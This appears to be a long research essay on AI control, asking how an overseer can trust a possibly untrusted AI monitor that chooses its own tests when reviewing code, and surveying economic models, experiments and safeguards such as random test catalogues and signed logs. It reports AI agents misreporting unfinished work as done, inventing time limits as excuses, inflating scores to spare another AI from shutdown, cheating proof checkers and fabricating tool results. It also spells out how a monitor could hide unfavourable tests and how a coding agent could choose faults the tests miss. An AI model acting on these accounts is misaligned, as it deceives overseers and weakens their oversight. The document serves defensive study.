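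If the receiver does not know how many experiments the sender could run, the outcome depends on whether the sender could have gained from one more favourable result. Dai and colleagues give an example with three possible decisions, which for an overseer might be rejecting a change, releasing it to a few users and releasing it to everyone. Suppose the evidence so far justifies only the limited release. The sender could privately run a conclusive test and disclose the result only if it was good. It could gain a full release this way and would lose nothing if the result was bad. If the sender discloses no such test, the receiver has reason to suspect that it hid a bad result. When the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about the number of possible experiments, this suspicion leaves the sender worse off than if it could commit to hiding nothing.

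Suspicion helps an overseer less when the overseer can only approve or reject. Once a clean report has won approval, the monitor gains nothing from a better result, so it has no reason to look for one in secret. Dai and colleagues show that, however uncertain the judge is about the number of experiments, the prosecutor can still get all 60 convictions in some equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone). If the number of experiments has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which the judge assumes the worst about anything the prosecutor has not proved, and the prosecutor reveals the full truth. The theory does not predict which equilibrium would occur.

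Selective disclosure may not even help a monitor if the overseer expects it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) models a sender who does all the testing in private and a receiver who doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. A seller with one test would choose a test that every good product and a third of bad products pass. If the seller can run a varying number of tests, two on average, it chooses a stricter test that only a fifth of bad products pass. It repeats this test as often as it can and shows the buyer a single pass if there is one.

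With the repeats, a bad product still ends up with a pass to show a third of the time. A buyer who allows for the hidden attempts is exactly as persuaded as in the first case and puts the chance of a good product at 75%, while one who takes the pass at face value puts it at 83%. A complete log protects the buyer who takes the pass at face value, but would not help the one who already allows for hidden attempts. Repeating the test also works only if its results vary by chance, as they might if a monitor tested random inputs.

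### Paying for an investigation

An overseer might try to make good tests worthwhile instead of punishing poor ones. Economists call the overseer's situation delegated expertise, in which someone hires an expert to gather information but can't observe how thoroughly the expert looked.

*Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu, 2026) includes AI auditors among its examples because they choose how extensively to test a system before certifying it. In the paper's model, an intermediary secretly chooses an investigation and bears its cost, but can't alter or suppress the result. The client can base the intermediary's pay only on the decision that follows. For a monitor, this would mean one reward if the overseer approves the change and another if the overseer rejects it.

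A flat fee is enough if the intermediary values every outcome exactly as the client does, give or take a constant. Sharing the client's priorities to a lesser degree is not enough. An intermediary that cares half as much about the outcome but bears the full cost of investigating will generally investigate too little. In other cases, the client needs a set of payments that makes the desired investigation the intermediary's own best choice, and such payments may not exist. If they do, and the client can set them freely, the lowest expected payment is:

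the intermediary's outside option + the cost of investigating − the value it already places on the resulting decisions

The outside option is what the intermediary would get by refusing the job.

This might fail with a monitor. Suppose the monitor values any approval at 10 units, and the overseer offers it 10 units more for a rejection than for an approval. The monitor would no longer care which decision the overseer made, but if testing took any effort, it would do best to run no tests. With a larger bonus, it would prefer rejections, as a prosecutor prefers convictions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes were faulty and the overseer rejected any with at least a 5% chance of a fault. Tests that flagged all 20 faulty changes and 380 sound ones would get all 400 rejected, because 5% of the flagged changes would be faulty. These numbers are illustrative and ignore the effort of testing. The problem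 is that neither bonus depends on whether the monitor was right.

The contract works much better if payment can depend on the facts, once they come to light, as well as on the expert's report. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) prove that the client can then get the expert to carry out any feasible investigation and report honestly, even though the client sees neither the investigation nor the evidence.

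For example, suppose running a set of tests lowers the monitor's utility by 1 unit. The tests have 75% power and never raise a false alarm, and the prior probability of a fault is 2%. The overseer rewards the monitor for reporting a real fault and penalises it for clearing a faulty change. It also penalises false alarms so that the monitor doesn't flag everything. Testing changes what the monitor receives only if there is a fault and the tests expose it, which happens 1.5% of the time. For testing to be worthwhile to the monitor, the reward and the penalty for clearing a faulty change must add up to more than 1/0.015, or about 67 units. If the monitor also values getting a faulty change approved at 50 units, they must add up to more than about 117. These figures are illustrative, but the overseer needs stronger incentives to get thorough testing when faults are rarer or the monitor values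 approval more.

Whitmeyer and Zhang also identify conditions that make the contract more expensive. An expert who dislikes risk needs compensation for uncertain pay. If the client can't impose penalties, it may have to pay the expert more than the investigation is worth to them. Most importantly, the client needs some information about the facts that doesn't come from the expert, and Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" without it.

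That information doesn't have to be conclusive. Baseball teams give scouts a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, but the team assesses the player itself before deciding. The bonus depends only on the team's decision, which partly reflects independent evidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang warn that such a contract may be unable to motivate some investigations, may pay the expert more, and may distort the client's decisions.

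### How well these models fit an AI monitor

Some of the assumptions suit AI monitors better than they suit people. An overseer that runs the monitor's tests on the overseer's own machines can record which tests the monitor chose and prevent it from changing the results. The overseer can also announce an approval rule and have software apply it without exceptions.

The assumption that the overseer can judge the investigation is less likely to hold. Kamenica (2019), reviewing this research, explains that it concerns decision-makers who understand how the information was generated and update their beliefs rationally. The judge knows that the investigation incriminates exactly three in seven innocent people, but an overseer rarely knows the comparable error rate for a set of software tests. One reason, raised in a discussion on the forum LessWrong also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, is that defining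 all the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. An overseer who overestimates how well the tests detect faults will accept weaker tests than the table suggests.

The models also usually assume that everyone knows what the investigating party wants. The overseer of an untrusted monitor doesn't know whether the monitor wants faulty work approved, how strongly it wants this, or whether it wants this for every change or only for those from a particular coding agent. The payment formula of Youmbi Fotso and colleagues includes the value the intermediary places on the decision, so an overseer who doesn't know that value can't calculate the payment. The quota rule avoids this problem only if the monitor shares most of the overseer's goals.

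Payment in these models has no obvious equivalent for an AI monitor, which has no wage and no outside option. The developer usually pays for the computing time its tests use. The monitor may still behave as if tests were costly, since reminders about cost made coding agents run fewer of them. These models describe what an investigator with certain goals would gain by doing, but they are not evidence that any AI monitor has such goals or would pursue them as carefully as the models assume.

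### Whether training rewards could replace payment

Training is the closest substitute for payment. Developers often train language models by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If they scored a monitor's reports on changes they already knew to be sound or faulty, the score would depend on both the report and the truth, as Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract requires. They can also make penalties as large as they like and include more faulty changes than occur in practice. If half the training changes were faulty, the reward and penalty in the earlier example would need to exceed only 2.7 times the cost of testing, instead of 67 times.

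How a reviewer is scored matters as much as how it is paid. OpenAI tracks the share of its code reviewer's comments that lead to a fix. If that share were the only training reward, a reviewer would lose nothing by missing a fault and could score well by commenting only on obvious ones. Rewarding approvals or rejections would have the same weakness as paying for them.

Even a well-designed reward differs from a contract, which gives the expert a reason to investigate each new case, whatever the expert wants. Training shapes the monitor's behavior in advance, and the monitor may receive no reward when it reviews real work, so the developer is relying on habits learned in training to carry over. They might not carry over to kinds of fault that the training cases left out, such as errors in restored accounts. A monitor that could distinguish training cases from real ones might also test thoroughly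 only in training. Economic theory can't determine how likely either failure is, and apparently no published experiment has trained a monitor this way and then examined which tests it chooses on real work.

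## How often AI investigators test too little, and why

If monitors with no motive to hide anything often investigate badly, an overseer can infer little about a monitor's intentions from one weak investigation, and should trust clean reports less even when every monitor means well. No published study appears to measure how often monitors under-investigate when they review code. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models choose tests to find something hidden, and from heavy users of coding agents.

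### Testing what one expects to pass

In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a language model sees three numbers that satisfy a hidden rule. It proposes three more, learns whether they also satisfy the rule, and tries to work out the rule. Suppose it sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two", when the rule is really "numbers in increasing order". If it proposes 8, 10, 12, the answer would be yes under either rule, so the model can't tell which is right. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but the answer would be no if the guess were correct, so the model learns that it was wrong.

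The eleven models in the experiment often proposed numbers that fitted their own guess at the rule, which made them slower and less likely to find it. They found the rule 42% of the time on average. Instructions designed to counter the same habit in people raised this to 56%, so the models could choose better tests than they did by default.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses similar games to measure directly how models choose tests. The share of a model's tests that proved its current hypothesis wrong ranged from 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, and was much lower for models that preferred to test examples their hypothesis covered. If each test independently had that chance of exposing a wrong hypothesis, the hypothesis would survive three tests 55% of the time with Llama-4-Maverick and 7% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B.

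A monitor with this habit could easily choose the three tests in the permissions example. If it reads the code and guesses that every account gets the permissions of its role, it will tend to test accounts where it expects that guess to hold. But number games are much simpler than code review, and the models knew there was a rule to find.

### Investigators that did not use their best tool

In *AUDITBENCH*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator a more realistic task. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in ordinary conversation. Others appeared only in particular situations, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

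The researchers trained each behaviour into four models, making 56 models in total. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It knew the target model had a hidden behaviour because its instructions were to find it. It could chat with the target, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target in each setting, or 896 per setting.

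One of the extra tools was text completion. A language model normally answers as an assistant, but if it receives plain text without the chat format, it continues the text and may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. Two other tools were user sampling, which makes the target write the user's next message, and prefilling, which lets the investigator write the opening words of the target's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues offered each tool in a plain version, where the investigator had to write its own prompts, and in a version where a helper model wrote varied prompts and returned all the target's responses.

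| What the investigator could use | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three plain tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |

These figures measure how often an investigator falls short when nobody has given it a reason to spare its target. With chat alone, the investigator missed the behaviour in almost two thirds of its attempts.

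Text completion was the most effective tool when it came with a helper, but the plain version, without one, made no difference. Investigators given the plain version never used it in two thirds of their investigations. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the helper version reliably exposed in models trained on documents. Both versions used the same underlying technique, so the roughly 23-point difference in overall success came from how investigators used it. Part of the difference came from the number of prompts, because the helper runs many at once, and part came from their variety.

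Investigators also ran weak tests. When they had the prefilling tool, they often made the target begin its response with words it would probably have used anyway, which is unlikely to reveal anything new. An overseer who only counted uses of the tool would have counted these weak tests too.

### Distraction and missed clues

Giving the investigator more information sometimes made it less successful. In one setting, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it could read summaries of 50 test conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had held with the target. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat only, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the others almost never raised.

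The summaries changed what the investigator found as well as how much. In 41 of 64 investigations with summaries, it identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 with chat only. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 with chat only. Likewise, if an overseer gives a monitor the results of an earlier review, the monitor might investigate the problems listed in that review better and everything else worse.

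In other cases, the investigator had a good clue but didn't work out how to use it. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases directly into the code. A tool that reads the target's internal activity pointed to the closely related format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

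Poor choices do not explain every failure. Some targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the more effective training against admitting it. Investigators found the behaviour in only 22.2% of their attempts on these targets, averaged across tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even a conscientious investigator might have had no powerful test available for them.

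The percentages shouldn't be applied to code review, because Haiku knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas a monitor must decide whether a change has any fault at all. On the other hand, a stronger model might have used its tools better, and a program is easier to test than a model trained to conceal something. In code review too, an investigator with access to a good test probably won't always use it, or use it well.

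### Stopping early and avoiding failures

The researchers kept prompting the AuditBench investigators to continue until they had written the required amount, but agents in everyday use can often stop early. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes problems he saw while using AI agents at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Most of his examples involve Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 working on long, difficult tasks.

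Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then claimed to have finished, much like the agent that opened 11 of 80 files. It was most likely to skip tricky parts whose completion was hard to see. In its final report, it typically listed everything it had done and omitted or played down what it hadn't. But if Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted immediately that it had not.

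He tried to make the agent continue by giving it a checklist to complete before stopping and having it launch a second AI to review whether it had done everything. When the reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent sometimes replied that it had run out of time, although there was no time limit. If it had a budget, it used the budget as an excuse to stop. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to do more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Requiring more steps from a monitor could similarly lengthen its log without improving its investigation.

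When agents launched other AIs to review their work, they sometimes gave instructions that led to much less critical reviews. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to the agents' general tendency to downplay problems. An overseer should therefore write a monitor's instructions without help from the agent under review. Reviewers that Greenblatt instructed himself gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work, but they were much more likely to miss cheating if he didn't tell them what kind to look for.

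Even a question asked in good faith can be too narrow to reveal a problem. Greenblatt once had an AI build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When he asked to see some examples, the AI presented them neatly and mentioned no problem. When he asked if there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

His observation most relevant to test selection, which he marks as less certain, is that agents seemed reluctant to do anything that might reveal a flaw in their own work. They preferred narrow tests of individual pieces of code, which they could be confident would pass, to tests of the whole finished program. They tested the whole program surprisingly badly even when he explicitly asked them to. In one case, Opus 4.5 was supposed to change how a program ran its tasks. It added new versions of most functions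 but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code.

Greenblatt guesses that training is partly responsible. If failing tests tended to come with low scores, a model could learn to avoid tests that might fail while still appearing to test thoroughly. He also thinks the agents may have poor judgement about this kind of testing. He does not see any of the behaviour as intentional sabotage, and suspects that it comes from habits and rationalisation more than from a goal the model consciously pursues.

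If Greenblatt's guess is right, the distinction between innocent and strategic under-investigation is less clear. An agent with this habit isn't planning to get a faulty change approved, but it avoids the tests most likely to expose a fault. Monitors might not have the habit, however. He was watching agents test their own work, and a monitor rewarded for finding faults in other agents' work could have learned to seek out the tests most likely to expose them.

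All of this is one expert's experience, without counts or a comparison group. He says his tasks were harder and less closely supervised than most, which probably made the problems more common. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

### Judging one's own work

The agents that Greenblatt describes had an obvious connection to the work they tested. Other researchers have measured whether such a connection makes an AI judge more leniently, which matters when a monitor and a coding agent are the same underlying model, as they are at OpenAI.

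In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge the same work in different settings. In the baseline, the work appeared in a new conversation as supplied by the user. In the others, it appeared as the model's own output, either earlier in the conversation or in the same response as the judgement. Because the work was identical, the researchers could attribute any difference in ratings to how it was presented.

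In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. The baseline ratings ranked a random working fix above a random broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Ratings rose more for broken fixes, where accuracy mattered most, than for working ones.

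In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in a program's comments meant to make the model write insecure code, and kept only the cases where it did. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure change when the change appeared as the model's own work. Some individual ratings changed even more. After Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email, it sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when judging the leak as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

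The bias often disappeared when another model had written the work, even if the conversation presented it as the judging model's own. It persisted in some cases, including a set of prewritten scenarios about scam emails and suspicious pop-ups. Simply telling a model that it had written something made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

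A company can therefore avoid most of this bias by starting the monitor in a new conversation, as many review tools already do. Testing a monitor only on code from other sources can also mislead the company, because the monitor could do well there and still be lenient towards its own output. Khullar and colleagues consider the bias unlikely to have the same cause as deliberate collusion, but it has a similar effect.

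In the experiments, the models read a piece of work and scored it without choosing or running any tests. A model that is too confident in its own code might also test it less, but the experiments did not measure this.

### Judging a model that faces shutdown

A monitor might also be lenient because of what will happen to the AI it reviews. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues had a model score 20 answers by another AI, knowing that the other AI would be retired if it scored too low. The researchers designed the answers to fail. Models sometimes inflated the score, and did so more when records showed that they had worked well with the other AI.

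Other researchers later repeated the experiments on five models and found the same trend in most of them, though the size of the effect replicated less consistently. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

Researchers also tested whether models were protecting AIs in particular. On four models, they replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score and kept the rest of the history the same. The models' behaviour did not differ significantly between the two versions, though this doesn't prove that the effects are equal. The result suggests that the leniency may have more to do with the consequences of a low score than with loyalty to other AIs. If so, an overseer could reduce it by not telling the monitor what depends on its report.

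Models respond very differently to such a situation. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang gave four models decisions about shutting down themselves or another model. Their responses included overriding the shutdown, refusing the task, and complying fully. An overseer therefore can't assume that a result for one monitor applies to another.

Neither experiment involved choosing tests. The model that inflated a score already had the answers and the standard for marking them, so someone else could check its false verdict against the same evidence.

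### Agents that investigated without being asked

There is also evidence that AI agents have looked for wrongdoing by other AIs without being told to. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The agents could send messages, report problems, and read one another's accepted proofs in a shared library.

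The agents had solved 37 problems properly when one discovered that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission, turning a difficult statement into a trivial one that the automatic checks would accept. Over about 27 minutes, the trick spread through the library and private messages, and agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems.

About 14% of the agents used the trick despite instructions not to cheat. About 24% objected to it by warning others, complaining or proposing fixes, and the other 62% never became aware of it. Some of the objectors checked suspicious proofs before objecting. One ran its own test to confirm that a fraudulent proof could pass, then published a warning and filed a bug report.

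This counts against the idea that AI agents will generally overlook one another's misconduct, even when they are copies of the same model. Unlike in the scoring experiments, agents here also chose a test that could incriminate another AI. But they were competing for problems. Once the system accepted a proof, nobody else could claim that problem, so every fraudulent proof took an opportunity away from honest agents. One of the objectors found the trick only after losing a difficult problem to it. A monitor that wants a change approved instead has an incentive to overlook misconduct.

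The 62% of agents that did not notice the fraudulent proofs are harder to interpret. All the agents could read the library containing the proofs, but checking it was not their job and would have taken time from their own problems. Their failure to notice is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly an agent would check proofs it was assigned to review.

### The missing experiment

In some of these studies an AI chose what to test, and in the others it had a reason to be lenient. The table leaves out Yang's experiment, which was about shutdown decisions rather than investigating or scoring work.

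| Evidence | Did the AI choose its own tests? | Did it have a possible reason to be lenient? |
|---|---|---|
| *Failing to Falsify* and *FALSIFYBENCH* | Yes | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Greenblatt | Yes | Yes, it was testing its own work |
| Khullar and colleagues | No, it only gave ratings | Yes, it was rating its own work |
| Potter and colleagues | No, it only gave scores | Yes, a low score meant shutdown |
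| DeepMind's 100 agents | Yes, in some cases | No, cheating by others cost it problems |

Only Greenblatt's observations have a yes in both columns, but they include no comparison that could distinguish leniency from poor judgement. No published experiment appears to vary an AI investigator's reason to be lenient and measure the effect on the tests it chooses.

Such an experiment would give the same monitor the same faulty changes under two conditions, one where it learns that a rejection leads to the shutdown of the model that wrote the change, and one where it learns that a rejection has no consequences. The researchers would set aside the monitor's verdict and rerun its tests on the faulty program and a corrected version, as Zhao and colleagues did, but with expected results from an independent source. The difference in detection power between the two conditions would show how much the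 prospect of a shutdown affected the monitor's choice of tests.

Because ordinary performance is so uneven, the experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor's tests normally exposed 35.5% of the faults, the success rate of the AuditBench investigator with chat alone, and that the motive reduced this by ten percentage points. The researchers would need about 330 independent cases in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even a clear result would apply only to a motive the researchers supplied in the instructions, and a monitor that acquired its own motive in training might choose its tests more carefully.

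## Taking the choice of tests out of the monitor's hands

An overseer can limit the damage from poor testing without knowing whether the monitor is dishonest or just bad at choosing tests. The mildest restriction sets how many tests the monitor must run. The strictest relies on required tests, which the overseer chooses either as a fixed set or at random.

### A stated minimum

Suppose the overseer requires at least ten tests for every change. The monitor can no longer run only three, but in the permissions example it could still test ten ordinary employees, or measure ten times how quickly the permissions page loads. The rule doesn't stop the monitor from choosing weak or irrelevant tests like these. It takes little computing time, but ten passes in the log may reassure the overseer more than they should.

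A minimum works better if it specifies what the tests must cover, such as at least one account of every status. The monitor then has to test a restored account, but it can still pick a weak test and check only that a restored employee can edit documents. To prevent that, the rule would have to require the monitor to compare all of the account's permissions with the list for its role, at which point the overseer has more or less written the test.

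Meeting a minimum can also increase activity more than it improves results. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an Indian environmental regulator doubled its rate of inspections at a random set of industrial plants. According to an earlier version of the paper, this brought inspections up to the prescribed minimum, and inspectors became more than twice as likely to cite these plants for violations. Yet compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, because the experiment required the regulator to assign them at random.

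An overseer could also let the monitor choose tests, but only from an approved list. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) analyses a buyer who wants the better of two products and sees only whether each passes a single test. If the two sellers choose how difficult their own tests are, the buyer picks the worse product 23.1% of the time. Banning roughly the hardest fifth of tests lowers this only to 23.0%, whereas a buyer who sets the best pair of tests herself lowers it to 16.7%. But if she has to give both products the same test, she is wrong at least 25% of the time, which is worse than letting the sellers choose. These sellers compete with each other and don't know how good their products are, so the percentages don't apply to a monitor that has already spotted a fault.

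### A plan fixed before any result

The overseer could have the monitor submit a list of tests before running any, and have the system run the whole list. This prevents the monitor from stopping early. For example, a monitor that planned to test guests, employees, administrators and restored accounts could not quit after the third group. But if the monitor has already read the code, it can leave restored accounts out of the plan from the start, or fill the plan with weak and irrelevant tests.

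The plan is harder to manipulate if the monitor has to write it from the task description, before seeing the code. The monitor can't deliberately choose tests that avoid a fault it hasn't seen, although it might guess where the fault is, especially if the coding agent is the same underlying model. But the plan will miss problems that only the code reveals, such as a special rule for one customer.

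Scientists use a similar method, called preregistration, to stop themselves from changing an analysis after seeing the data. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) applies it to experiments on coding agents, with software that blocks a run if the rules, code or prompts differ from the registered versions. An overseer could enforce a monitor's plan in the same way, but there appears to be no published test of this.

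The main drawback is lost flexibility, since a good investigator changes course when a result looks odd. The overseer can restore most of it by letting the monitor add tests but never remove them. The remaining drawback is the time taken by planned tests that earlier results have made pointless.

### Tests drawn at random from a catalogue

A company could instead keep a catalogue of tests, for example one for each combination of role and account status, and have the system draw some of them for every change. The monitor then can't favour weak or irrelevant tests or stop early. The catalogue may still contain poor tests, and the overseer may have the system draw too few, but the monitor controls neither problem.

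The formula for the 80 files also gives the chance of drawing at least one test that exposes the fault. For example, if the system draws 10 tests from a catalogue of 50, the chance is 69% if five of the 50 would expose the fault, 20% if only one would, and zero if none would. The formula failed for the files when the investigator knew which ones to avoid, but it holds here even for a dishonest monitor because the system draws the tests.

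Drawing tests from separate groups can help. Suppose the 50 tests cover ten account statuses, with five tests each, and the system draws one test per status. If all five tests for restored accounts would expose the fault, the system is now certain to catch it.

Someone has to write the catalogue and keep it up to date, and a new feature has no tests until they do. Random tests are also less well targeted than tests a good investigator would choose. An overseer could measure whether unpredictability outweighs these drawbacks. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment on market inspections that the overseer could use as a model. The experiment randomly varied how predictable the visits were and how often they took place, so that the effect of each could be estimated separately.

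### Tests proposed by a trusted model

A trusted model can read the change and propose tests for the system to run. Unlike tests from a catalogue, these are specific to the change. The monitor has no part in choosing or running them, so it can't make them weak, irrelevant or too few.

The trusted model may still do so by accident. It is usually the weaker model, and in the security benchmark the weakest reviewers missed about two thirds of the flaws. But the AuditBench investigator did better when a helper model wrote its prompts, so even a capable investigator may benefit from tests written by another model. No published experiment appears to measure how many faults a trusted model's tests would expose in a stronger model's code.

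Having a trusted model choose the tests takes computing time and leaves the overseer with that model's blind spots, which a coding agent familiar with the model might be able to predict. The trusted model should take the expected test results from the specification, because models that have seen faulty code often write tests that accept the fault.

### Why the system must write the log

These measures work only if the overseer knows that the tests ran. The overseer can't rely on the monitor's own report, because AI agents sometimes report results from tools they never used. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 models using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs contained a reported result even though no tool had run. These are low estimates, because the detection rule missed about a third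 of the runs that an AI judge flagged.

People can miss these made-up results too. Three annotators marked 100 of the runs as correct or incorrect, with access to the task descriptions but not the right answers. In eight cases, the majority accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run nothing.

The main cause was the surrounding software, which allowed a model to request a tool and give its final answer in the same message, and then ended the run before the tool could start. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool. One model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a more standard interface. Most of the models were also old or small. Newer coding agents seem to do better. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* found that, in 12 attempts, most of the 14 configurations never reported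 the job as done after taking a shortcut.

Agents' false claims tend to be reassuring. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims in coding agents' work reports and found that 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. However, users had challenged all of these claims, and they have more reason to challenge a false report of success than a false report of failure.

The system that runs the tests should also record them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the model can only request a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and issues a receipt with the time, a signature, and hashes (short codes that change if the data changes) of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a test that never ran. The log also has to be stored where the monitor can't edit it, or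 the monitor could delete the record of a failed test.

The log should record the command that the system executed, which may differ from the one the monitor requested. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real Claude Code sessions. Claude Code's command tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, special character sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. Judgements based on the agents' transcripts attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, but the software between the model and the program had caused more than half of them.

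The log also has to record which version of the program the system tested. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both of its practice cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. If each log entry includes a hash of the program, the overseer's software can reject a clean report on a different version.

### What required tests guarantee

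Suppose the overseer requires three independent tests, each with a 40% chance of exposing a fault. All three miss the fault with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so their combined detection power is about 78%. The monitor can't lower this power, even if it spends the rest of its budget on irrelevant tests.

If its own tests have power f and are also independent of the required ones, the total power is:

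d = 1 − 0.216(1 − f)

This gives 78% if the monitor's own tests have no power and 89% if they have 50% power. With a prior of 2%, the required tests alone reduce the chance of a fault after a clean report to 0.44%. An overseer who approves changes below 0.5% could therefore approve this one even if the monitor contributed nothing. With a prior of 20%, the chance would still be 5.1%.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the tests being independent. If the three tests were copies of one another, the floor would be 40%, and a clean report would reduce a 2% risk only to 1.2%.

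The floor also depends on the monitor being unable to alter the tests, including their code, data, expected results and environment. If the monitor creates the accounts that a required test uses, for instance, it controls part of that test. The system should therefore set up each test itself, on a fresh copy of the program.

The author of the work must also be unable to prepare for the tests. The 40% in the example is an average over possible faults, and a coding agent that knows the tests can choose a fault that they have zero power to detect. Ghosh found that when no honest solution can pass the visible tests, some current models already write code that merely satisfies them.

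Drawing the tests at random helps only if at least one test in the catalogue would expose the fault. A coding agent that knew all 50 tests could choose a fault that none of them would expose, or one that only a single test would expose, which leaves a 20% chance of detection. Keeping the catalogue secret makes this harder, but the agent may learn something about it from each rejected change, so the overseer has to keep adding tests.

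Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee as well. Suppose a coding agent resubmits the same faulty change after each rejection, and the system draws new tests each time that have a 78% chance of catching the fault. The agent has about a 70% chance of getting the change through within five attempts. An overseer should not let a later pass cancel an earlier failure until someone has found and fixed the cause.

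### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on making inspectors more independent comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plants traditionally chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants.

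The researchers placed about half of the plants in the new system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

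Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for airborne particles. Auditors reported 7% of readings as over the limit, but in the repeat measurements, 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

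The experiment was about false readings, not the choice of tests. Regulations already specified which pollutants to measure and required three visits a year. Some auditors probably investigated too little, since plants paid them about 24,000 rupees on average for audits that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly. But they seem to have hidden this by inventing readings, which a system-written log would expose.

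The researchers also introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The results therefore support independence and checking in general, but not any particular rule about who chooses the tests.

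Random assignment may also be less useful with AI monitors. It prevents a coding team from choosing a lenient monitor, but that achieves little if every available monitor is a copy of the same model.

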